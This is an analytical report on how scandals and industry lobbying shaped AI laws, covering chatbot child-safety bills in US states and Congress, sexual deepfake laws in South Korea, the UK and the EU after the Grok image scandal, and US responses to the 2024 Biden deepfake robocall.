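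SB 243 had also faced opposition, which its author, Steve Padilla, reduced by changing the bill. Late amendments dropped outside audits, exempted video games and smart speakers, and delayed some requirements. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund, came to prefer it as the alternative to AB 1064. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, still opposed both bills. Meanwhile, the child-safety groups Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support, and the paediatricians called the weakened bill a potential "empty gesture". Two people cited by Lima-Strong said Newsom's office had consulted on the final amendments.

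The definitions suggest that the companies cared less about how many products a law covered than about what it required. According to CCIA, AB 1064 applied only to systems that remembered past conversations, asked unprompted questions about emotions and sustained a dialogue on personal matters. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, a comparison of twelve state statutes, place that three-part test among the narrowest in use. They think SB 243's definition, which CCIA was willing to accept, will probably cover many general-purpose chatbots. A vague definition is more worrying, though, when being covered by it means a ban.

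Advocates blamed money for the veto. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". In the first half of 2025, the four main trade groups disclosed just under $500,000 in California lobbying on all their bills, against about $95,000 for Common Sense and Tech Oversight California. Those figures leave out the final months, when the lobbying probably peaked. Newsom may also have had political reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *AI chatbot safety bills under threat as Newsom ponders restrictions* (2025) observed that he might need money from technology entrepreneurs if he ran for president in 2028. Or he may simply have thought the bill went too far.

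The contrast supports a qualified version of the view that narrow bills pass because few oppose them. AB 1064 passed both chambers despite opposition from trade groups, and Bauer-Kahan, who wrote it, said the outcry over the chatbot cases helped to carry it. The deaths were enough to persuade the legislature but not the governor, who could sign a milder bill instead.

### The 2026 chatbot bills and Google

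Early in 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska introduced very similar chatbot bills. *Six states, one playbook*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, compares them with a law Oregon passed that March and finds three main differences.

- Five of the six bills exempted chatbots that sit inside another service. Georgia's did not. The exemption could have spared companies such as Meta and Google, which build chatbots into products people already use.
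- The bills limited who could take a company to court. In the strictest versions only the state attorney general could do so, and some attorneys general lack the staff or money for such cases.
- The bills narrowed the circumstances in which the extra rules for children applied. Arizona's applied them only to an account holder who was a minor, so a company might have ignored signs that someone without an account was a child.

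Google lobbied for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing, but this does not prove that Google wrote them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered questions about the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress told Transformer that he had seen no model bill and that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. His group disliked the wording on minors in Hawaii's bill, which it thought could force companies to check users' ages or collect more data about them.

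Critics worried that a weak law would be worse than a delay. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a different bill in Hawaii, feared that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), backed by consumer and survivor groups, gave legislators a model text to rival the drafts companies were circulating.

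By September, all of the six states except Arizona had chatbot laws. The enacted versions keep some features that worried the critics. Eichen and Leong report that all five leave enforcement to the attorney general, and that Idaho and Nebraska cap penalties at $500,000 per operator, a trivial sum for a company of Google's size. Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska also protect the developer of a model when another company builds an unlawful chatbot on it.

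But companies did not get everything they wanted. Colorado requires operators to estimate the age of all users and treats every unlawful output as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $5,000. Georgia can fine an operator $10,000 a day per affected user for knowing violations, and it has the most detailed parental control requirements of the twelve laws.

President Trump's executive order on AI asked Congress not to override state laws on child safety, which cleared the way for Republican and Democratic states alike, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). These laws may therefore have passed quickly partly because neither the White House nor the companies opposed them.

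### The Kids Online Safety Act

Congress has faced a similar choice between a stricter and a looser bill. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) mainly covers social media and other online platforms. The Senate version would impose a "duty of care", requiring platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent or reduce harms to minors such as sexual exploitation, suicidal behaviour and eating disorders. The Senate passed an earlier version by a wide margin in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

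On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, by 266 votes to 117. It contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address the listed harms, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. The package would also regulate chatbots, for example by barring them from claiming to be licensed professionals. KOSA's main Senate sponsors, Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said they would not support a bill without the duty of care.

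The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's version of the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and blocked it. Paul argued that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability.

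The Senate was not due to resume legislative business until 9 November, after the midterm elections. The sponsors could then seek an ordinary floor vote instead. Even if the Senate passes its bill, the two chambers must reconcile their versions before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise both bills expire, and supporters must start again in the next Congress.

As with AB 1064, the strictest provision was the obstacle, and legislators passed a bill after dropping it. Some opponents had reasons other than money. Paul objected on free speech grounds, as did the American Civil Liberties Union, which also opposed the House bill. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who voted for KOSA in committee, feared that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people. Wilson's scheme doesn't account for opponents who bear none of the costs, yet a civil-liberties objection can stop a bill that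 few companies oppose.

### Laws that passed over companies' objections

Chatbot bills became law in 2026 at roughly the same rate as AI bills of all kinds did in 2025, although they should pass more often if low costs to companies were enough. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills across 34 states in 2026, and at least a dozen became law. The comparison is a little unfair to chatbot bills because a state with five competing bills needs only one law, and a dozen laws among 34 states is a much better record. Still, most of these bills failed even with sympathetic victims and, in many cases, modest requirements.

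Companies also lose fights over narrow laws. In 2025 Google quietly campaigned against California's AB 566, which requires browsers to let users automatically tell websites not to share their personal data. Google emailed small businesses, including one in Rhode Island, and asked them to sign a petition in the name of a group it funds. The same tactic had helped defeat a similar bill a year earlier. AB 566 passed (CalMatters, *Google launched behind-the-scenes campaign against California privacy legislation; it passed anyway*, 2025), and Newsom signed it. Before the last vote, the bill's author had delayed the start date to 2027 and added protection from liability for browser companies. No victim's story had made AB 566 famous, so its passage is also a problem for the incident view.

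Some strict proposals have attracted almost no dissent. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for the GUARD Act, which would require age checks, create criminal penalties and ban AI companions that simulate relationships with minors. Tulfo and Liu (2026) reported in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* that the Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill. But senators risk little in a committee vote, and two months later the Senate had not scheduled a floor vote.

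Connecticut is stronger evidence because it enacted a rule much like the one Newsom vetoed. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A defender of the opposition view could answer that large developers have far more jobs and influence in California than in Connecticut. That may be right, but it makes the view harder to refute, since almost any strict law outside California could then count as an exception.

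Opponents can also weaken a law after it passes. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered discrimination across many industries, passed before its opponents could stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that legislators weakened it in 2026 under pressure from Governor Jared Polis. A full test of the opposition view therefore has to follow laws after they pass. When Connecticut's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, companies will have to make their companions safe enough for minors there or stop offering them, and their responses will also test Newsom's prediction of a total ban. Character.AI, which several families had sued, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025, before a law required it.

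## Sexual deepfake scandals and laws outside the United States

Dozens of American states passed sexual deepfake laws within a few years of one another, so it is hard to tell what any one scandal changed. South Korea and the United Kingdom are clearer cases because in each country a single scandal dominated the news for weeks, one national legislature could respond, and the dates of its laws are on record. Both countries also largely lacked the kind of organised opposition that stopped AB 1064 in California, although the British scandal involved a product owned by one of the world's richest men.

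### South Korea's amendments of September 2024

In August 2024, a public outcry began in South Korea over Telegram group chats where users made and shared sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Activists protested in Seoul on 30 August, and the public called for tougher punishment, as The Star's *South Korea to criminalise watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reported.

South Korean police had handled more than 800 deepfake sex crime cases in 2024 by late September, up from 156 in all of 2021, according to SCMP's *South Korea to criminalise watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes*. Legislators therefore had evidence of a problem that had been growing for years, as well as a scandal.

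In South Korea, making a sexual deepfake was already a crime if the maker intended to distribute it, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos*. The offence did not cover people who viewed or saved the images, so if one person in a chat room made them and hundreds saved them, prosecutors could use it only against the maker. They also had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the images.

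The legislature closed both gaps within a month. On 25 September, the legislation and judiciary committee passed a bill punishing people who knowingly possess or view sexual deepfakes, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* (2024). The full National Assembly passed it the next day, 27 days after the Seoul protest. Buying, saving or watching the material now carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,600). The maximum sentence for making it rose to seven years, whether or not the maker meant to distribute it, according to Outlook India's *South Korea To Criminalise Watching Or Possessing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*.

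Kingdon's framework explains the speed fairly well. The proposal was simple because it extended an existing offence to more people. The politics were easy too. Daum's *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024) lists the bill among 70 bipartisan bills the Assembly passed that day. The penalties applied to individual users, so Telegram and AI developers had little to lose.

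South Korea had already tightened its digital sex crime laws in response to the "Nth Room" and "Doctor's Room" cases, in which groups on Telegram sexually exploited victims. In 2021 it authorised undercover investigations of such crimes against minors. After the 2024 scandal the legislature extended this power to cases with adult victims, and police have had it since June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Seoul police officer detained over AI sexual deepfakes, thousands of illegal files*. The extension took far longer than the new penalty, perhaps because undercover powers need procedures and court supervision, while a penalty needs only a few lines of text.

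### What the police figures show

Police recorded many more deepfake cases after the amendments, and then apparently fewer.

| Period | Deepfake sex crime cases in South Korea |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 |
| 2024, to late September | More than 800 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | About 1,170 (26.5 percent of 4,411 digital sex crimes) |

The amendments criminalised acts that had been legal, so some increase after 2024 was bound to follow even if nobody's behaviour changed. Police also ran a special crackdown over both of the later periods, and victims may have become more willing to report, so the rise does not mean that the law failed.

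Definitions add to the difficulty. The Korea Herald's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* explains that the South Korean authorities use a broad category, which can include AI-assisted blackmail or deception of children. It reports 1,553 deepfake cases in the first year of the crackdown and 1,827 offences under the broader legal category.

The later fall of about a quarter is also hard to interpret. The second year's figures come from The Korea Times' *Teenagers account for nearly half of digital sex crime suspects* (2026). The total of 4,411 almost exactly matches the total implied by the previous year's figures, in which 1,553 cases made up 35.2 percent of all cybersex crimes. The match could be a coincidence, but until the police publish a consistent series, the fall is weak evidence that the law has deterred anyone.

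The figures for offenders are clearer. Teenagers made up nearly 62 percent of deepfake suspects in the first year and 59.5 percent in the second. Cho Seung-no, head of a Seoul police cybercrime team, told a forum hosted by Amnesty International Korea in August 2026 that many young suspects had treated the images as entertainment for their friends and did not realise that the offence was serious. A longer maximum sentence can hardly deter people who don't know the crime is serious, and the juvenile justice system would deal with many of them anyway. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports that speakers at the forum asked for better education as well as policing.

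Few suspects go to jail before trial. In the second year police apprehended 3,430 people for digital sex crimes of all kinds and formally arrested 147 of them. They put more effort into pursuing people who run illegal websites and apprehended 38 main suspects, 5.7 times the annual average for 2023 to 2025. With foreign help they closed about 70 sites or deleted the original content from them.

The greatest obstacle to enforcement is getting data from foreign platforms. During the 2025 crackdown, police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 58 percent. South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime, although the Council of Europe invited it in 2023. Cho urged the government to join. The National Assembly was able to make viewing sexual deepfakes a crime within a month because it has authority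 over people in South Korea, but the new penalty did not make foreign platforms answer the police.

South Korea's state-run National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response helped 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger in 2025, up from 111 in 2018, when it began collecting the data, according to The Korea Times' *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (2026). These figures cover all digital sex crimes, including secret filming, and some of the growth must come from more people knowing the centre exists. More than 90 percent of its work is requesting the removal of unlawful content.

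In December 2025 investigators in Busan used new powers to get court approval to enter a Telegram chat room under a false identity. They identified one suspected distributor as a serving police officer in Seoul, whom police detained in September 2026. Investigators suspect him of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew between March 2022 and July 2026. If they are right, he continued for almost two years after the legislature raised the penalties, which suggests that the higher penalties may do little to deter offenders. He had also been investigated in a similar case before he joined the police, and prosecutors had suspended the indictment.

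### The British offence that had not started

Britain had more law in place than South Korea when its own scandal came. The Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image without consent, including a deepfake. A minister had also made sharing such images a "priority offence", which requires platforms to take steps to keep users from encountering them rather than wait for complaints. Making an indecent image of a child was already illegal.

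The gap concerned people who made deepfakes of adults without sharing them. On 5 February 2025 the House of Lords agreed to an amendment on this in the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. Section 138 of the Act makes it a crime to intentionally create such an image without the adult's consent or a reasonable belief that the adult consents. It also covers asking someone else to create one, even if no image results.

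The Act became law on 19 June 2025, when it received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. But ministers often decide when each part of a British Act takes effect. In July a minister told Parliament that section 138 would come into effect "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025). By early January 2026 the section had still not taken effect.

### The Grok scandal

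Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In December 2025 Musk announced a feature that let Grok edit images. Users found they could post someone's photograph and have Grok turn it into a sexualised picture, which then appeared publicly on X. Some of the people in the photographs were children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok had generated three million photorealistic sexualised images. MPs used that figure in a letter with 48 signatures, published on TheyWorkForYou as *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026). The nonprofit AI Forensics sampled 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal clothing, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit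 image generation on Grok*. AI Forensics used another AI model to estimate ages, which classified 2 percent of the people as 18 or younger.

These figures are not counts of crimes, because some people in the pictures may have consented, and a picture can be sexualised without meeting the legal definition of an intimate image. But even a small fraction of three million would be a very large number of victims. Unlike the Korean scandal, this one centred on a single identifiable company.

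The British government acted within days. On 5 January Ofcom, the communications regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X limited image creation to paying subscribers. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the House of Commons that limiting the feature to subscribers amounted to "monetising abuse" and that the creation offence would come into force that week (Kendall, 2026, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*). She also promised to make it a priority offence and to ban nudification tools.

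The offence took effect a little later than Kendall had said it would. Section 138 had gone almost seven months without commencement regulations when Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, signed them on 15 January, three days after Kendall's speech. They brought the section into force on 6 February. In *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, Davies-Jones (2026) linked the decision to the "intense public concern" of the preceding weeks.

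Critics asked why ministers had needed a scandal to act. According to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*, a Liberal Democrat peer told the Lords that ministers could have brought the offence into force months earlier but had waited "until women and children were victimised on an industrial scale". Another member of the Lords had asked on 5 January why it was delayed. Levitt (2026), in *Intimate Image Abuse*, replied two weeks later that ministers start criminal provisions by regulation so that they have time to manage the effects. That is reasonable as a general practice, because police and courts have to prepare for new crimes, but it does not explain why the remaining preparation took so little time once the scandal broke.

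### The ban on nudification tools

Kendall also promised action against the makers of the software. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. Companies can commit the offence, and directors or managers who consented to it are also guilty.

The offence depends on what a reasonable person would conclude, in all the circumstances, the tool is for. Whether the people in the images consented does not matter. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool without the subject's consent.

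An app that advertises that it can undress people in photographs plainly falls within this definition. Grok is a harder case because it edits pictures of every kind, and Kendall said that the ban would apply to "tools designed to create" such images. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a reasonable person would regard a general image editor as supplied for this purpose, perhaps because the company knew how people were using it and left the feature on. The developer could point to its filters in response. The ban is therefore likely to affect developers of general image models mainly by giving them a reason to install filters and keep records of them.

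*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) attributed the ban to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, who had led a review of online pornography. Ministers did not credit the ban to Grok when they tabled it. IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* reported that the government was already working on such a ban before Kendall spoke. The Crime and Policing Bill was already before Parliament, so the ban needed no separate bill.

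The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and the ban took effect on 29 June. That two-month wait was much shorter than the one for section 138, which suggests that the criticism in January had some effect on ministers. A separate offence covering tools that generate child sexual abuse images was already in the bill, and it carries a longer maximum sentence of five years, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. But it did not take effect as quickly, and in July 2026 the official text still marked it, in the section headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as not yet in force.

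The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, a duty much like the one in the American Take It Down Act, and to stop users from uploading them again. It provides for bringing AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

This last change addressed a problem that the Grok case had made obvious. The Online Safety Act covers search services, services that produce pornography, and services where users can encounter one another's content. A chatbot that makes an image for one person in private may be none of these. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* records Ofcom's decision on 3 February 2026 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. Ofcom could investigate what people posted on X but,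 according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, not the separate Grok service for producing the same images.

### Ofcom's unfinished case against X

Enforcement has been much slower than legislation. Kendall told the Commons that the investigation "must not take months and months". Nine months later, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October 2026, described a case that was still open, with no provisional finding against the company. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must publish its provisional view and let X reply before making a final decision. It could then fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

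The October update also narrowed the case. Ofcom had found that X sometimes showed pornography to accounts without age checks, though only in particular conditions and for reasons not directly related to Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside the questions about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. This may help Ofcom finish sooner.

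X has meanwhile introduced measures to limit the spread of manipulated images, before receiving any penalty. The company was under pressure from several regulators and facing a great deal of bad publicity at once, so no one can say how much the threat of a fine contributed. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor.

### The European Union's ban

The EU already had two relevant laws. Its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and bans a short list of AI practices, which did not include generating sexual images of people without their consent.

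In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Later that year the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December.

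Legislators added the ban in the months after the Grok scandal, which suggests that the scandal prompted it. They could act quickly because a regulation amending the AI Act was already in progress. The same regulation postponed the Act's much broader duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators may not have traded the ban for the delay, since governments and companies that say they need time to prepare can support a postponement on its own merits.

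Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether the new ban was the best response. She found that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

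In her view, the existing law should have prevented the scandal, and the Commission's investigation will show whether the EU can enforce it. If regulators cannot act when the content is clearly illegal, they are unlikely to do better with disinformation or addictive design. A supporter of the ban could reply that the EU also needed the ban because the Digital Services Act covers platforms but not standalone nudification apps. But her criticism still applies to Grok, because X already had a duty to assess the risk.

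### Which laws the scandals caused

In the table, the British and European intervals start on 5 January 2026, when Ofcom first demanded answers from X, and the South Korean interval starts with the protest in Seoul.

| Measure | Position when the scandal broke | Time taken | Likely effect of the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's penalties for viewing and possession | Crime only to make deepfakes for distribution | 27 days to passage | Caused the law, or brought it forward a long way |
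| UK creation offence | Enacted, but not in force | 32 days to commencement | Brought forward the start |
| UK ban on nudification tools | Government already planned it | 114 days to Royal Assent, 175 to commencement | At most a modest acceleration |
| EU ban | No specific ban in the AI Act | 203 days to entry into force, 331 to application | Probably caused its inclusion |

South Korea offers the strongest case that a scandal caused a law. The new offences closely match the facts of the scandal, since they punish people who viewed the images in chat rooms as well as those who made them. The country had also tightened its law after the earlier Telegram cases. Even so, the rise in police cases might have led the Assembly to act within another year or two without the scandal.

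Parliament had passed Britain's offence of creating sexual deepfakes before the Grok scandal, but ministers had never set a date for it to take effect, so nobody knew how long the delay would last. The scandal ended that delay. Accounts of lawmaking can easily miss this effect, because comparing only the dates of the scandal and the Act would suggest that the scandal had no effect, while looking only at the date the offence came into force might give the scandal credit for the whole law.

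The scandals did much less for enforcement than for lawmaking. Legislators can pass a bill and ministers can sign a regulation within days if the public demands it. Investigators need evidence from companies, some of them abroad, and must give the accused a chance to answer.

During the Lords debate on Grok, a speaker warned that without a strategic approach to new kinds of AI abuse the country would go on "lurching from one crisis to the next". The South Korean researcher Heo Min-sook similarly said at the Amnesty forum that the law always lags behind crimes that exploit new technology. Both were arguing for rules that apply before a particular abuse becomes notorious. The British ban on nudification tools partly meets this aim, because it applies to the supply of a tool before anyone has used it on a victim, but it covers only a kind of abuse that the public already knew about.

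## The 2024 Biden robocall and election deepfake rules

In the United States, a federal agency acted on a deepfake robocall imitating President Biden in 18 days, even faster than South Korea's legislature had acted, and did so without a new law. State legislatures also acted, but most would probably have done so without the call.

### The call and its makers

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The message said Republicans were pushing Democrats to vote in their primary, called this "a bunch of malarkey", and urged listeners to save their votes for November. It falsely implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in the general election.

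Steve Kramer, a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, wrote the script. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services and broadcasting, later fined him. Its order, *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), shows how little effort the deception took. Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, at 8.57 on Saturday morning and had two recordings by 10.13. The magician, whom Kramer's father paid $150, made them with ElevenLabs software. By 7.12 on Sunday evening, the telemarketing firm Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

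Kramer also falsified the caller ID, a practice called spoofing. He chose the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was leading an effort to persuade voters to write in Biden's name. The former chair started getting calls from puzzled voters within minutes and spent the next day trying to correct the message.

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that follows suspect calls back from one phone company to the next, found that many of the calls had entered the network through Lingo Telecom in Texas. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a sister company. New Hampshire's attorney general announced the link to Life on 6 February, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Kramer's role became public on 23 February, when the magician described it to NBC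 News. Kramer, who had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call, admitted his role three days later.

Kramer testified that he wanted to send a wake-up call about the dangers of AI and described the robocall as "my one good deed this year", according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. If that is true, he staged the event to change the law, and by Birkland's definition it was closer to a protest rally than to a focusing event. But Kramer kept quiet for weeks, although someone who wanted to expose a danger would have had good reason to come forward sooner. The magician also said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

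### Why the FCC could rule in 18 days

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", in most cases requiring the consent of the person called. On 8 February, the FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that AI-generated voices count as artificial, reasoning that no person is speaking when a voice is cloned. The FCC was interpreting an existing law, so no legislature had to vote, and the ruling took effect on release.

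They had also done much of the work before the calls. The FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023 and said that voice cloning appeared to fall under the existing restrictions. In comments dated 16 January 2024, five days before Kramer's calls, 26 state attorneys general asked the agency to confirm this. No commenter opposed it. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel proposed the ruling on 31 January, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The commissioners adopted it on 2 February, before New Hampshire had announced where the calls came from.

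The FCC's inquiry makes it hard to believe Kramer's claim that the regulations would never have changed without him. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), thought Rosenworcel was responding to both the New Hampshire calls and the attorneys general. The robocall most likely sped up a decision that the agency was already close to making.

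The ruling also changed less than the FCC's headline suggested. The agency announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, but as the legal alert *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) noted, callers may still use them if they follow the restrictions on other artificial voices. Kramer's calls played a recording, so the words "prerecorded voice" arguably covered them already.

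Other federal measures moved more slowly. In September 2024 the FCC was still proposing further rules on AI-generated calls, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The Federal Election Commission had asked for comments on whether to prohibit deceptive AI in campaign advertisements. Congress had several bills pending, including one that would have made distributing paid political messages with deceptive AI-generated audio a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). In May 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen complained in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that the federal government was still failing to act on political deepfakes.

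### Fines, a trial and a lawsuit

Federal and state authorities pursued the people and companies behind the calls under laws that did not depend on the February ruling.

| Case | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| FCC against Lingo Telecom | Caller-ID authentication rules | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | State crimes of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all charges, June 2025 |
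| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer | Voting Rights Act, Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state election laws | Default judgment, November 2025: $22,500 and a permanent injunction |

The FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID and would have had the same case if a human impressionist had recorded the message. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo broke the rules under which phone companies vouch for the accuracy of caller IDs. The FCC had never before taken enforcement action over those rules (Dori, 2024).

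The criminal case tested whether existing state law could punish the deception itself. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that the jury acquitted Kramer though he had admitted creating the calls. His defence had tried to direct the jury's anger at the Democratic National Committee, which had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar at Biden's request.

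Kramer never appeared in the civil case, so the plaintiffs won without a trial. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he has refused to pay either the judgment or the FCC fine, and said he ignored the lawsuit because he had been acquitted. The phone companies, by contrast, agreed to make changes. Lingo agreed to check its customers more thoroughly, and Life and Voice Broadcasting settled with the League of Women Voters by promising measures against misleading robocalls.

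### Election deepfake laws in the states

Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on 21 October 2026, lists each state bill on election deepfakes and its outcome. The totals below count each state once, in the year it first enacted such a law.

| Year | States with a first law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 (California and Texas) | 2 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3 (Michigan, Minnesota and Washington) | 5 |
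| 2024 | 16 | 21 |
| 2025 | 7 | 28 |
| 2026, to 21 October | 5 | 33 |

Two of the 33 states no longer have a law. Massachusetts's, passed in November 2024, expired in February 2025, and a federal court struck down Hawaii's. That leaves 31, the same number given in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* in July 2026.

Most of the laws allow a campaign to use a deepfake if it carries a label disclosing that AI generated or altered the material. The R Street Institute, a think tank, found that 18 of the first 20 states had chosen this approach. Some states have stricter labeling rules. Colorado, for example, also requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and the time of creation.

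A few states prohibit deceptive deepfakes even when they carry a label. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas, but it may be wrong about Oregon. The Brennan Center (2024) wrote in August 2024 that every new law that year, which would include Oregon's, had required disclosure. Courts have been more suspicious of prohibitions than of disclosure requirements, and judges blocked much of a 2024 California law that moved toward prohibition.

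Both kinds of law usually apply only for a fixed period before an election, most often 90 days, though Texas uses 30. This restricts speech only in the weeks when a fake would be hardest to correct. Most of the laws also exempt news organisations and obvious satire.

### What the robocall added

Five states had already passed election deepfake laws before the robocall. Another 16 passed them in 2024, bringing the total to 21, and 12 of those 16 acted by the end of May, within about four months of the call. The number and timing of these new laws are the best evidence that the robocall made a difference.

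But 2024 was also the first presidential election year since generative AI tools had come into wide use, and some bills predated the robocall. Wisconsin, which passed its law in March 2024, already had a Senate bill on the subject the previous November. Other fakes were also in the news. Johnson (2024), surveying state bills on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 six weeks after the robocall, opened with AI-generated images of Donald Trump surrounded by Black people, some of them made by a radio host's team.

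One election deepfake bill failed in New Hampshire in February 2024, the month after the calls, and the legislature sent another for study in March. A local victim may have helped a later bill pass, but the state did not enact its first such law until July, after 12 states that had not received the calls.

If fading attention to the robocall made laws harder to pass, states whose legislatures met in 2024 should have been more likely to pass election deepfake laws than states that had to wait until 2025. Of the 42 states that had no such law and held regular sessions in 2024, 16 (38 percent) passed one that year. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had no regular session until 2025, and all three passed laws then, more than a year after the call. Three states are a small sample, but there is no sign that waiting made a law less likely.

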